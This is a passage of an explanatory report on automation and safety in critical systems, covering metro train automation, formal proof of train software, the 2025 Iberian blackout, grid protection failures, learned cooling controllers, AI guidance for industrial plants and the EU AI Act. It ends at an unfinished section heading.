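Automatic driving returned to the Red Line in December 2024 and to the whole network on 15 June 2025. For about three weeks in between, manually driven Blue Line trains shared tracks with automatic Yellow Line trains, according to *Red Blue Green and Yellow Line ATO Inspection* (2025) by the WMSC, the Metro's safety regulator. The WMSC had delayed the expansion in April because Red Line trains kept overrunning their stopping points at platforms. The GW Hatchet (2025) reports about 220 overruns on the Red Line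 in roughly four months, compared with 144 on the entire network in 2023. *Metro expanding full train automation to all lines for the first time* (Leon, 2025) reports that later tests on the Green and Yellow lines produced 37% fewer overruns than the Red Line tests, but this comparison means little without the number of station stops in each.

An overrun is a fault in the driving and gives little evidence of whether the system can detect a stopped train. On detection, WMATA's *Metro to launch Automatic Train Operation on the Blue, Orange, and Silver* (2025) reports no safety problems and no trains passing red signals in automatic mode since December 2024. This is encouraging, but it is the operator's own account of six months, and trains had also run for years without a similar collision before the one in June 2009.

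Drivers remain in the cab and take over in bad weather, when workers are on the track, and when trains in both directions share one track. Metro has raised the speed limit on some stretches from 55 miles per hour to 75. At the braking rate used above, this increases the stopping distance from about 300 metres to about 560, excluding any delay, so detecting the train ahead correctly matters even more.

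### What the proof on Line 14 covers

Line 14 of the Paris Metro opened in 1998 without drivers. To show that its safety software was correct, the engineers used the B method as well as testing. The B method is a mathematical language for specifying a program and proving that the finished code meets the specification. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) presents the project as a successful large-scale use of the method. The engineers produced 86,000 lines of code from more than 110,000 lines of models.

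A simplified example shows how such a proof works. Let x be the position of the front of a train, v its speed, t the delay before it brakes, a its braking rate and L the point where clear track ends. The train is safe as long as

x + vt + v² ÷ (2a) ≤ L.

The engineers prove that this condition holds when the program starts and that no step of the program can make it false, so it holds after any number of steps, in whatever order events occur. A tester could try a train at 20 metres per second with 260 metres of clear track, and again with 259, but could never try every combination of speeds, positions and events. Bonvoisin (2017) makes this argument for the Paris operator in *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*, writing that a proof covers every possible behaviour of the software, whereas tests only sample it. Engineers who work with the method report that neither later tests nor passenger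 service revealed a bug in the proven software. They have an interest in saying so, but the record is still unusual for a program of that size.

The proof does not show that the specification is right. If the engineers enter a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared and the real brakes achieve only 0.8, a train travelling at 20 metres per second needs 250 metres to stop instead of 200. It can then run 50 metres past the limit although the proof contains no mistake. Likewise, a proven program at Fort Totten would still have sent the second train forward, because the track circuit showed the block as empty. Bonvoisin lists the same limitation, that the proof covers only the software or hardware the engineers have modelled, and adds that the work needs rare skills.

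Later projects for the New York subway extended proof from single programs to the whole control system. The engineers had to write down what they assumed about each part and about the surrounding railway. This gives maintenance staff a list of things to check, since the assumptions may still be wrong.

### A law that lets computers stop trains

On 12 September 2008, a commuter train in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, ran past a red signal and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The commuter train's driver had been texting, and no equipment on the train could stop it automatically. A month later, the US Rail Safety Improvement Act required railways to install positive train control, a computer system that can override the driver, on main lines that carry passengers or certain poisonous materials.

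With positive train control, a computer on the locomotive compares the train's position and speed with the limits ahead. It warns the driver to slow down when necessary, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. It has to act early, because a heavy freight train that slows at 0.2 metres per second squared needs a kilometre to stop from 20 metres per second. According to METRO Magazine's *FRA Announces Full Implementation of PTC on U.S. Railroads* (2020), the technology should prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, trains entering work zones, and trains running through switches left in the wrong position.

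In automatic train protection, the computer can slow or stop the train, but it can't make the train go faster than the driver wants. A false alarm therefore usually only delays the train, unlike a false activation of MCAS, so it is much easier to justify letting the computer override the driver.

The original deadline was the end of 2015. Congress moved it to the end of 2018 and allowed extensions of up to two years, which almost all of the 42 railways then covered received, according to the GAO, the auditing office of Congress. The GAO mentions problems with software and suppliers. The railways also had to make their systems work together, because one company's trains often run on another's tracks. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Next Steps for Positive Train Control Implementation* (2019) records that positive train control was running on 87% of the required route by June 2019. On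 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that it was operating on all 57,536 required miles.

The federal government provided about $2.6 billion in grants and loans for positive train control, according to Railway Age's *PTC Implementation Q1 2020 Status Report Infographics* (2020), and the total cost was well over $10 billion. When the Federal Railroad Administration wrote the detailed rule in 2010, it estimated the costs would be about twenty times the safety benefits. Most people who die on American railways are trespassers or users of level crossings, and positive train control does little for either group. The same money might well have saved more lives at crossings. But the law did fix the weakness that Chatsworth had exposed, that one distracted person could defeat the whole signalling system.

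### A short list of hazards

The four hazards on METRO Magazine's list all depend on things engineers can measure, such as a train's position, its speed or the setting of a switch. Engineers can write a rule for each hazard, prove that the software follows it, and have the train stop when most faults occur. Nobody can write a comparable list for a city street, so driverless cars use learned control and the evidence for their safety is mostly statistical. Baruch Feigenbaum of the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that favours automation, argues in KSL's *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* that a fixed railway should be much easier to automate than a road.

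American cities have driverless taxis, but nearly all their metro trains still have drivers. This is partly because Waymo adapts its cars to existing roads, whereas an old metro has to rebuild its stations and signals. In April 2026 Washington's transit board approved a $913 million plan to run Red Line trains with nobody in the cab from about 2033. Streetsblog USA's *The Simple Design Change That Could Open the Doors to Automated Rail* (2026) describes platform doors 5 feet 7 inches tall at all 27 stations, new signalling equipment, and drivers who become attendants. The doors would keep people and rubbish off the track, so the software would have fewer hazards to handle.

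Honolulu built its driverless line from scratch, on an elevated track. The project's director says that automation has caused no accidents or injuries in three years. That is encouraging, but a short record on one new line can't rule out rare failures. Even on closed tracks, trains share the line with maintenance vehicles. In the week that Washington's transit board approved its plan to automate trains, one of these vehicles hit the back of a stationary Metro train and injured 11 people, according to FOX 5 DC's *WMATA board approves plan aimed at automating trains*. Officials have not linked that collision to the automatic system.

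In 1980, consultants for the Washington Metro tried to identify every event that could make its trains collide, but they left out failures in the components of the train control system.

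## Electricity grids: automatic protection and the Iberian blackout of 2025

A power grid can't be stopped safely the way a train usually can, because stopping it causes a blackout. Grids store little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. When they don't, automatic devices respond long before anyone in a control room could. On 28 April 2025, such devices disconnected one power plant after another in Spain, and within about 90 seconds mainland Spain and Portugal had no electricity.

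### How fast a grid loses its balance

Many power stations turn heavy rotors in step with the grid's alternating current, which in Europe completes 50 cycles a second (50 hertz). If customers use more power than the stations produce, the rotors make up the difference from their energy of motion and slow down, so the frequency falls. A surplus speeds them up. The inertia constant is the number of seconds for which the rotors' stored energy could supply the system's full rated power.

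Take an isolated 30-gigawatt (GW) system with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, which suddenly loses a 2 GW power station. The rotors hold 4 × 30 = 120 gigawatt-seconds of energy. That energy varies with the square of their speed, which puts a 2 in the denominator, and the frequency at first falls at

(2 × 50) ÷ (2 × 4 × 30) ≈ 0.42 hertz per second.

At that rate it would drop from 50 hertz to 49, where European grids start cutting off customers, in

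1 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 2.4 seconds.

In practice, the fall would slow as other stations and batteries added power. But an operator could hardly read an alarm in 2.4 seconds, let alone find the cause and choose a remedy. With half the inertia, the time would be 1.2 seconds.

### Relays, voltage control and load shedding

A protective relay measures the current or voltage at one point and opens a circuit breaker when the reading looks dangerous. One common type divides voltage by current. A healthy line at 230,000 volts carrying 1,000 amperes gives 230 ohms. A nearby short circuit might cut the voltage to 50,000 volts and raise the current to 5,000 amperes, which gives 10 ohms. The relay then disconnects the line within about a tenth of a second. It does this to protect the equipment in front of it, regardless of how much the rest of the grid depends on that line.

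Frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid, but voltage varies from place to place. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Long high-voltage lines produce reactive power when they carry little current and absorb it when they carry a lot, so a lightly loaded grid tends to have high voltage. Automatic voltage regulators on large generators make the generators absorb more reactive power as the voltage rises. Grid operators can also connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power.

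Load shedding is the last defence against a shortage of power. As the frequency falls past set levels, relays cut off blocks of customers so that the rest keep their supply.

### From oscillation to collapse

A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, published its final report on the blackout in March 2026. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the findings. The morning had been ordinary and sunny, with Spain exporting about 5 GW. Shortly after noon, power and voltage began to swing. The first oscillation repeated about every 1.6 seconds, and the panel traced it to power electronics in one area of southern Spain. In the second, which repeated every five seconds, distant parts of the European grid swung against each other.

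Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors during the low-voltage phases of the oscillations. The times in this table come from Power Magazine and ENTSO-E's press briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

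| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | First oscillation |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | Second oscillation |
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage climbs; large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts (MW) |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar power disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar power disconnects |
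| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with Europe; load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

The three disconnections before 12:33:19 removed 2,010 MW, and earlier reductions at large and small plants brought the total loss to more than 2.5 GW. Continental Europe keeps enough reserve to survive the sudden loss of 3 GW, so this loss alone should not have caused a blackout. The greater danger was rising voltage at the plants still running, because each plant that disconnected also stopped absorbing reactive power.

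### How plants that protected themselves brought down the grid

High voltage can destroy insulation and electronics, so it is sensible for a plant to disconnect when the voltage gets too high. But each disconnection can raise the voltage further and cause other plants to disconnect. Suppose that the grid is at 434 kilovolts (kV), that four plants are set to disconnect at 435, 437, 439 and 441 kV, and that losing any one of them raises the voltage by 3 kV. A disturbance that raises the voltage by just 1 kV disconnects the first plant, and the voltage rises to 438 kV. That disconnects the second plant, the voltage rises to 441 kV, and the last two disconnect together. If all four had been set to 440 kV, the same disturbance would have disconnected none of them.

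Spain left very little room between the highest voltage it allowed on the grid and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. Its rules let the 400 kV grid run at up to 435 kV at times, whereas the usual European limit is 420 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The panel also found that some plants disconnected below the required voltage, or without the delay that would have kept them connected through a brief spike.

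The transformer near Granada tripped while the 400 kV grid beside it was at only 417.9 kV, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. A transformer connects two voltage levels, and the grid operator's readings can look normal on one side while the voltage on the other is too high. Many renewable plants also share a substation that belongs to someone else, so one relay there can disconnect all of them, even if each plant's own protection is set well.

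Most renewable plants were making the voltage swings worse before they disconnected. They operated at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. If such a plant produces 100 MW and absorbs 20 units of reactive power, then halves its output because the market price has changed, it absorbs only 10 units and the voltage rises. A plant in voltage-control mode would absorb more as the voltage rose. The Electric Power Research Institute, a research body funded largely by utilities, noted in slides for the Texas grid operator that Spain had required this capability for many years without using it (EPRI (2025)). Spain's grid operator planned to start using it in the last quarter of 2025, some months after the blackout.

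Conventional power stations were supposed to hold the voltage down. Spanish rules require their reactive power to match a reference value at least 75% of the time, but several large generators did not meet that target. The rules did not specify how quickly a station had to respond, and stations faced no financial penalty for missing the target.

Shunt reactors could have helped lower the voltage, but only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had to connect the rest by hand. The cascade ended 78 seconds after the voltage began its final climb. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reasonably names a lack of automation as one cause. Plants could disconnect automatically in a fraction of a second, but people had to operate much of the equipment that might have kept the voltage within the plants' limits. The panel wants automatic control of the reactors,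 and its simulations indicate that more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade.

### Why the last defences failed

The load-shedding relays worked as designed, but engineers had designed them for a shortage of power, and the main problem in Spain was excessive voltage. Disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further, because it reduces the load on the lines and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power. If a relay disconnects a district with many solar roofs, the grid also loses their output. The frequency fell to 48 hertz despite the load shedding, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*.

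The connection to France could not prevent the collapse either. When one part of a grid lags behind another, power flows between them and pulls them back into step. This pull strengthens until their rotors are 90 degrees apart, then weakens. As Spain lost generation, it fell too far behind to recover, and relays disconnected the alternating-current lines. The direct-current link doesn't depend on rotors staying in step, so it lasted three seconds longer, but its controls kept the power transfer constant instead of responding to the emergency.

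The panel simulated the blackout with higher inertia and found that Spain and Portugal would still have lost step with Europe. ENTSO-E's chairman, Damián Cortinas, said that even doubling the interconnection with France would not have stopped the blackout, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage*. Commentators had suggested that more inertia or more cables to France would have saved the system. Both measures could help in other emergencies, but neither addresses the high voltage that started this one.

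The official scale for classifying European grid incidents was poorly suited to the Iberian blackout. Spanish voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, according to the part of the final report that appears in the blog post *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). The scale counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, and the grid had collapsed by then.

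Restoring power took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Operators had to restart some power stations without outside electricity, build small islands of supply around them and join the islands together. Red Eléctrica (2026), Spain's grid operator, counts more than 7,000 remote switching operations. Several islands collapsed, including some in Galicia and Andalusia, and crews had to restore power to those regions from their neighbours.

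### Who was responsible

The panel did not assign blame. Its co-leader, Klaus Kaschnitz, said that "there is no single culprit" and that finding one was not the panel's job (translated from El Periódico's *La investigación europea sobre el apagón no señala culpables*, 2026). The members included one expert from Red Eléctrica and three from the Spanish regulator, although experts from Austria and Hungary led the work. The panel could not explain some of the early disconnections because owners of Spanish plants said they had no fault records for them, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*.

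The Spanish government's June 2025 report ruled out a cyberattack and described several causes, including miscalculations by the grid operator (Enlit). It also faulted power stations that were paid to control the voltage but failed to do so properly.

Red Eléctrica denies wrongdoing and argues that the events "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion" (Red Eléctrica, 2025), the rule that a grid must survive the loss of any one major component. This defence is weaker because most of the later disconnections followed from the earlier ones and so were not independent failures. A test of single failures can miss the weakness of a grid in which one trip readily causes the next.

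The large generating companies blame the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. Their association, Aelec, says the operator had ignored repeated warnings about voltage and ran the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, which comes from rotors that turn in step with the grid (Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026)). Independent evidence supports part of this. EPRI found that the number of voltage-controlling units scheduled for 28 April was the lowest recorded in 2025, and that nobody had replaced a generator that became unavailable the night before. A witness told a parliamentary inquiry that disconnections had multiplied by 4.5 between 2021 and 2023, and pointed to overvoltage trips on 22 April, six days before the blackout (Congreso de los Diputados).

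But some of the companies' own plants had absorbed too little reactive power or disconnected too early. The evidence supports each side's criticism of the other better than its defence of itself. The owners of many solar plants have a better excuse, because the rules required a fixed power factor. Cortinas says the problem was voltage control, not renewables. That is right about the technology, because a solar plant's electronics can control voltage very quickly, but Spain had added a great many of these plants before requiring them to do so.

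The Spanish regulator, the CNMC, will decide on penalties. In April 2026 it opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and 19 cases against power plants (Ara, *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout*, 2026), and more followed a week later. It expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and has left Red Eléctrica's until last (Qué!, *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico*, 2026). In October it criticised how Red Eléctrica had coordinated the restoration and warned that nobody had ever tested the whole process (González, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, 2026). By early December it had calculated its first proposed fines, for minor infringements (El Español, *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón*, 2026).

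### Ohio, 2003: an alarm that failed silently

Spain's operators could see the voltage rising but had almost no time to act. Before the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, operators in Ohio had plenty of time but didn't know that anything was wrong. At 2:14 p.m. a programming error stalled the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, a local utility. The screens didn't show that it had stopped, so the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy.

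Between 3:05 and 3:42, three of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and tripped. Each loss pushed more current through the remaining lines. Neighbouring grid operators telephoned about the trouble, but their reports did not match FirstEnergy's displays. The regional coordinator should have provided a second check, but it was having problems with its own analysis software.

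Just before 4:06 a relay disconnected a fourth major line that had no short circuit on it. The line was carrying very heavy current at low voltage, so voltage divided by current had fallen into the range that normally indicates a short circuit. The failure then spread through the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and by 4:13 about 50 million people had lost power. The US and Canadian task force concluded that cutting off 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line tripped could have prevented this. FirstEnergy's operators had an hour to do that, but they knew of no reason to black out part of two cities.

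The defect in the alarm is fairly easy to fix. Railway track circuits indicate danger when the signal is lost, but FirstEnergy's operators took silence from their alarm system to mean the grid was safe. An alarm system can send a test message every minute to a separate monitor, which sounds a warning if the message doesn't arrive. The monitor needs its own computer and software, or the same fault may silence both.

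### Virginia, 2024: data centres that left together

Customers can also disconnect themselves. On the evening of 10 July 2024, lightning-protection equipment failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Relays opened and reclosed the line several times, as they normally do in case a fault clears by itself. This caused six brief voltage dips in less than a minute and a half, and data centres responded by disconnecting about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid.

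The data centres had disconnected themselves from the grid. They have batteries and generators to protect their computers and cooling equipment from bad power, and the controls on many of them count voltage dips. After three dips within a minute, these controls switched the data centres to their own supply, where they stayed until somebody reconnected them by hand. One data centre can do this without anyone noticing, but dozens of them had much the same rule and were exposed to the same dips, so they switched together in a common-cause failure.

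Losing demand causes the opposite problem from losing a power station, because frequency and voltage rise. In Virginia the frequency barely moved, since the grid of the eastern United States and Canada is enormous, but operators had to disconnect equipment that was holding up the local voltage. In the isolated 30 GW system described earlier, the same loss would make the frequency climb at

(1.5 × 50) ÷ (2 × 4 × 30) ≈ 0.31 hertz per second.

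The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, set up a task force on large loads in August 2024 and published a review of the event in January 2025. In September 2025 it issued an alert recommending that utilities study how such customers behave during faults and agree limits with them. Utilities had to respond to the alert but not to follow its advice. Texas passed a law in June 2025 that lets its grid operator order large new data centres to cut their demand in an emergency. The law helps when power is short but does not address data centres that disconnect on their own. The Texas operator drafted a separate rule for that problem, which would require large electronic loads to stay connected through brief dips.

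The European panel recommends the same kind of rule for small solar installations. The rule is reasonable in both cases, although owners pay for the tougher equipment while everyone on the grid benefits, so few are likely to install it voluntarily.

### Machine learning in the control room

Relays and load shedding follow written rules with fixed thresholds. None of the devices that acted in Spain, Ohio or Virginia needed machine learning, and a neural network would add little to a decision that depends on one or two measurements.

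In 2025 and 2026, control rooms used machine learning mainly for forecasting. Britain's grid operator, for example, uses a system developed with the non-profit Open Climate Fix to predict solar output over the next few hours from satellite images of clouds. If a grid expects 10 GW of solar power and keeps enough spare capacity ready to cover its typical forecast error, cutting that error from 5% to 4% reduces the spare capacity it needs by 100 MW. If the forecast is wrong, people and ordinary automatic controls still have time to compensate.

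In 2025 California's grid operator announced a trial of generative AI software that searches reports of equipment outages and summarises them for engineers, who had been reading the reports themselves. Operators still decide how to respond, but if the software missed an outage, they would have a wrong picture of the grid, as in Ohio.

Researchers have gone further in simulation. The French grid operator, RTE, has run competitions in which learned controllers reroute power around overloaded lines, and the best of them keep a simulated grid running through many disturbances. Such controllers are useful for suggesting actions to an operator, who can test each one in a conventional model of the grid before using it. Letting a learned controller open breakers on its own would be much harder to justify, because it would have to learn from records of past emergencies, and before April 2025 Europe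 had no record of a blackout caused by a cascade of overvoltage trips.

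## Machine learning in industrial plants and utilities

Grid operators use machine learning mainly for forecasting, but in August 2018 Google announced that a machine-learning system was controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. Cooling is a good place to try this because the cooling plant already records thousands of measurements, energy use is a clear measure of performance, and water temperatures usually change over minutes, which leaves time to reject a bad decision.

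### From advice to direct control at Google

In a large cooling plant, chillers (essentially very big refrigerators) cool the water that absorbs heat from the building, and cooling towers release that heat outdoors. Running the towers harder reduces the power the chillers need. The balance that uses the least total power depends on the weather, the load and which machines are running, so fixed rules seldom achieve it.

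In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced a system that recommended settings to the operators, who decided whether to use them. DeepMind said that its AI cut the cooling bill by 40%. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that operators found the recommendations too much work to carry out and asked whether software could do it instead. The direct controller that followed repeats four steps every five minutes:

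1. Software in the cloud receives readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards combinations that would break the operators' safety limits or whose effects it cannot predict confidently, then picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The data centre's own control system checks that choice against a separate set of limits before carrying it out.

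If the learned controller breaks a limit, the plant automatically and gradually switches back to its ordinary rules. Operators can also switch the controller off at any time. The fallback is therefore the kind of software that has long run such plants, which is a much better backup than an inattentive driver.

Gamble and Gao reported savings of 12% when direct control began and about 30% nine months later, compared with the plants' earlier performance. These are Google's own figures, and they also include the effect of any other improvement made in the meantime. Google had kept the controller within a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety, which may help explain why the advisory system's figure was higher.

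### A fairer test at two commercial sites

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a similar controller, carried out with Trane, a supplier of building control systems. The two test sites were a university campus and a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the results of its actions which ones score best, in this case by using the least energy.

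Each time, the controller chose one of up to 100,000 permitted combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. Ten neural networks predicted the effects of each combination. Where they disagreed, the controller assumed a worse result. This invented example shows the method with a 45°F limit on the water temperature. Each sum adds the networks' disagreement to their average prediction.

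| Option | Highest water temperature (°F) | Power (kW) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.0 + 0.5 = 44.5 | 500 + 10 = 510 | Chosen |
| B | 44.6 + 0.7 = 45.3 | 470 + 10 = 480 | Rejected, because it may exceed the limit |
| C | 43.8 + 0.4 = 44.2 | 490 + 40 = 530 | Permitted, but A is the safer bet |

In about one decision in 20, the controller instead favoured promising options whose energy use the networks disagreed about, in order to learn more. These experiments still had to stay within the limits. They are much easier to accept in a building, where a mistake would probably just leave the building too warm, than in a chemical reactor.

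The learned controller and Trane's ordinary rules ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use site, and stayed within the comfort limits about as often as the ordinary rules.

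This is much better evidence than Google's comparison with the past, although the developers ran the trial themselves. The savings might not hold all year. The trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the controller saved less in hot weather, when the machines were already near full capacity. But the savings at a typical plant could be larger, because Trane had tuned its own rules beforehand.

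The researchers also found a failure that an ordinary accuracy test would have missed. Trane's rules had kept many settings almost constant, so the historical data contained little evidence of what happened when they changed. A network trained on these data learned to predict energy use from conditions such as the weather, without using the settings. Its predictions were accurate but useless for choosing a setting. The team found the problem by testing the network on comparisons whose answers engineers already knew, such as whether running two chillers at low load uses more power than running one. Records from a power station or waterworks that has followed the same rules for years would probably have the same gap.

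These trials are now several years old, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still treats them as two field experiments rather than evidence of broad, lasting use.

### Limits that the learned controller cannot change

The cooling projects share a design that also suits more dangerous plants. A learned controller looks for the best settings, while a simpler system, which engineers can test separately, enforces the limits. In a chemical plant, the simpler system typically has its own sensors and valves and can shut down the process. Engineers then have to prove only that this system will stop the process in time if the neural network makes a bad choice.

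Suppose that a reactor becomes dangerous above 200°C, that its temperature can rise by 2 degrees a minute, and that a shutdown takes three minutes to stop the rise. The safety system must act at or below

200 − (2 × 3) = 194°C.

This protects the reactor whether the cause is a strange output from the network, a software bug or a careless operator. But it depends on the assumption about how fast the temperature can rise. If the learned controller finds a more productive way to run the reactor in which the temperature can rise by 5 degrees a minute, a shutdown at 194 lets it reach 209, so the old limit no longer works. Engineers therefore have to limit how quickly the controller can change settings, or recalculate the shutdown point whenever they give it more freedom.

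Writing down the limits was hard even for cooling, because the facility managers had never needed to state them so precisely. The list grew to 59 limits on settings and 24 on measurements. Luo and colleagues found that some limits conflicted, leaving no permitted action, so the plant returned to its ordinary rules. Others were so tight that Trane's rules broke them too. Those mistakes were easy to notice because they interfered with control. A limit that is too loose causes no trouble until something goes wrong, and a controller that saves energy by working close to its limits is more likely than a cautious operator to reach it.

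The team also found sensors that reported in different units from the limits. If a limit of 45 is meant in Fahrenheit but the sensor reports Celsius, the check will pass water at 113°F. A second check doesn't help if someone has copied the same number into both.

A faulty sensor can also defeat the design. At one point the water temperature had a limit of 45°F, measured in the main supply pipe, but a chiller's internal sensor read 2 degrees higher than the pipe's. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47, which brought the pipe's reading to exactly 45. Luo and colleagues present this as a clever correction for a miscalibrated chiller sensor, which it was if the pipe's sensor was accurate. If the pipe's sensor had instead been reading 2 degrees low, the controller would have received the same data and made the same choice, but the water would have been at 47. A safety check that used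 the pipe's sensor would not have detected the error. A safety system therefore needs its own sensors, preferably of a different type.

### When attackers reach the safety system

The separate safety system can itself be a target. In 2017 attackers used malicious software, later named Triton, to get into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers shut the plant down, apparently because the attackers had made a mistake, and the shutdown led to the intrusion's discovery. The attack did not involve machine learning, but it undermined the assumption that a plant's ordinary controls and its safety system fail independently.

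An attacker who can reach both a plant's control system and its safety system can disable the safety system first and then deliberately disturb the process. A learned controller increases this risk if it needs a new connection between the plant and the internet, especially one that also leads to the safety system.

### Advice from nine security agencies

In December 2025 nine agencies from the United States, Australia and five other countries published joint advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and others, 2025) tells operators to understand the technology, check that they need it, make clear who is responsible for it, and build in human oversight and a way to fail safely. It recommends that any process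 using AI be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control. It also says that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent plausible but false information.

The guidance also describes how industry uses machine learning. Some industrial controllers contain small, already trained models that detect abnormal readings or balance loads. Other software warns of equipment faults or predicts when a machine will need maintenance, and suppliers have begun to build in models that predict how grid frequency will behave. Most of these uses inform a person or make minor adjustments rather than run a plant.

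As with MCAS, most warnings can be false when the danger is rare. Suppose a company monitors 1,000 generators, ten of which will fail within a month. A model that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones produces about 59 warnings, of which only nine are real. CISA therefore advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

The agencies are more cautious about direct control by AI than Google was in 2018. They advise operators to limit such control unless a human is in the loop, and they prefer designs that send data out without giving the AI permanent access to the plant. Google's controller ran in the cloud and sent commands back into the data centre, so a plant that copied this design would need a good reason for the connection and strong protection for it.

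The advice about human involvement is hard to apply to a controller that acts every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Google's operators found it too much work to carry out recommendations by hand, and a person who had to approve all 288 decisions would probably soon approve them without looking. The agencies also suggest asking for a human decision when a safety threshold is crossed or a second sensor gives a different reading. This is more practical because it saves people's attention for unusual cases.

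The guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary, and utilities don't have to report whether they follow it. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) alerted water companies to it the day after it appeared. This is evidence that the advice circulated, but not that anyone changed a control system because of it.

### What the EU AI Act counts as high-risk

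The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, will impose legal duties on high-risk AI, including rules on data quality, technical documentation and cybersecurity. AI is high-risk under the Act when it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines add a condition that the operator's government must have designated it a critical entity. The same software could then be high-risk at one water company and exempt at a smaller one. Petrochemical plants are not on the list, although AI that forms part of a regulated product can count as high-risk under a separate provision.

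The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples on each side of the line:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Adjusting traffic lights in response to traffic | Analysing traffic flow without changing the lights |
| Measuring pressure in a drinking-water system | Predicting maintenance on a gas pipeline that has independent safety systems |
| Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting the load on a network |
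| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions about shutdowns | Forecasting electricity demand |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026, confirms that AI used solely to improve performance or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A cooling controller like Google's would probably be exempt, because it saves energy and the data centre keeps separate limits and ordinary rules to fall back on. The exemption gives companies a useful incentive to keep the safety system separate, but its soundness depends on that separation, which a wrong limit or a shared sensor can undermine.

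The Commission's treatment of warning systems is less convincing. It exempts AI that warns a grid control room of a coming outage, partly because a false warning does not itself cause an outage. This reasoning overlooks missed warnings. In Ohio in 2003, the alarm software did not control the grid, but its failure to alert operators kept them from acting for an hour before the blackout. The Commission also exempts a system that detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check, though this system is hard to distinguish from the high-risk one in the table.

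The amendment postponed the duties for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The EU's reason was that technical standards and the national bodies meant to check compliance were behind schedule. It is reasonable to wait until companies can find out how to comply, but the delay also lets more systems avoid the rules. McCann FitzGerald explains that systems already in use before the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private utility can therefore install a high-risk system in 2027 and run it for years outside the Act. A controller that retrains itself every day, like the one in the Trane trial, may come to behave quite differently over those years, even if nobody changes its design.

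## How a car without a steering wheel is allowed on the road

Industrial plants that use learned controllers usually keep the ordinary controls, so that simpler software or a person can take over. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat taxi, has no built-in steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla put the first few into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. It had not asked the US government for an exemption, although the federal brake standard requires a pedal.

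### Certifying your own car

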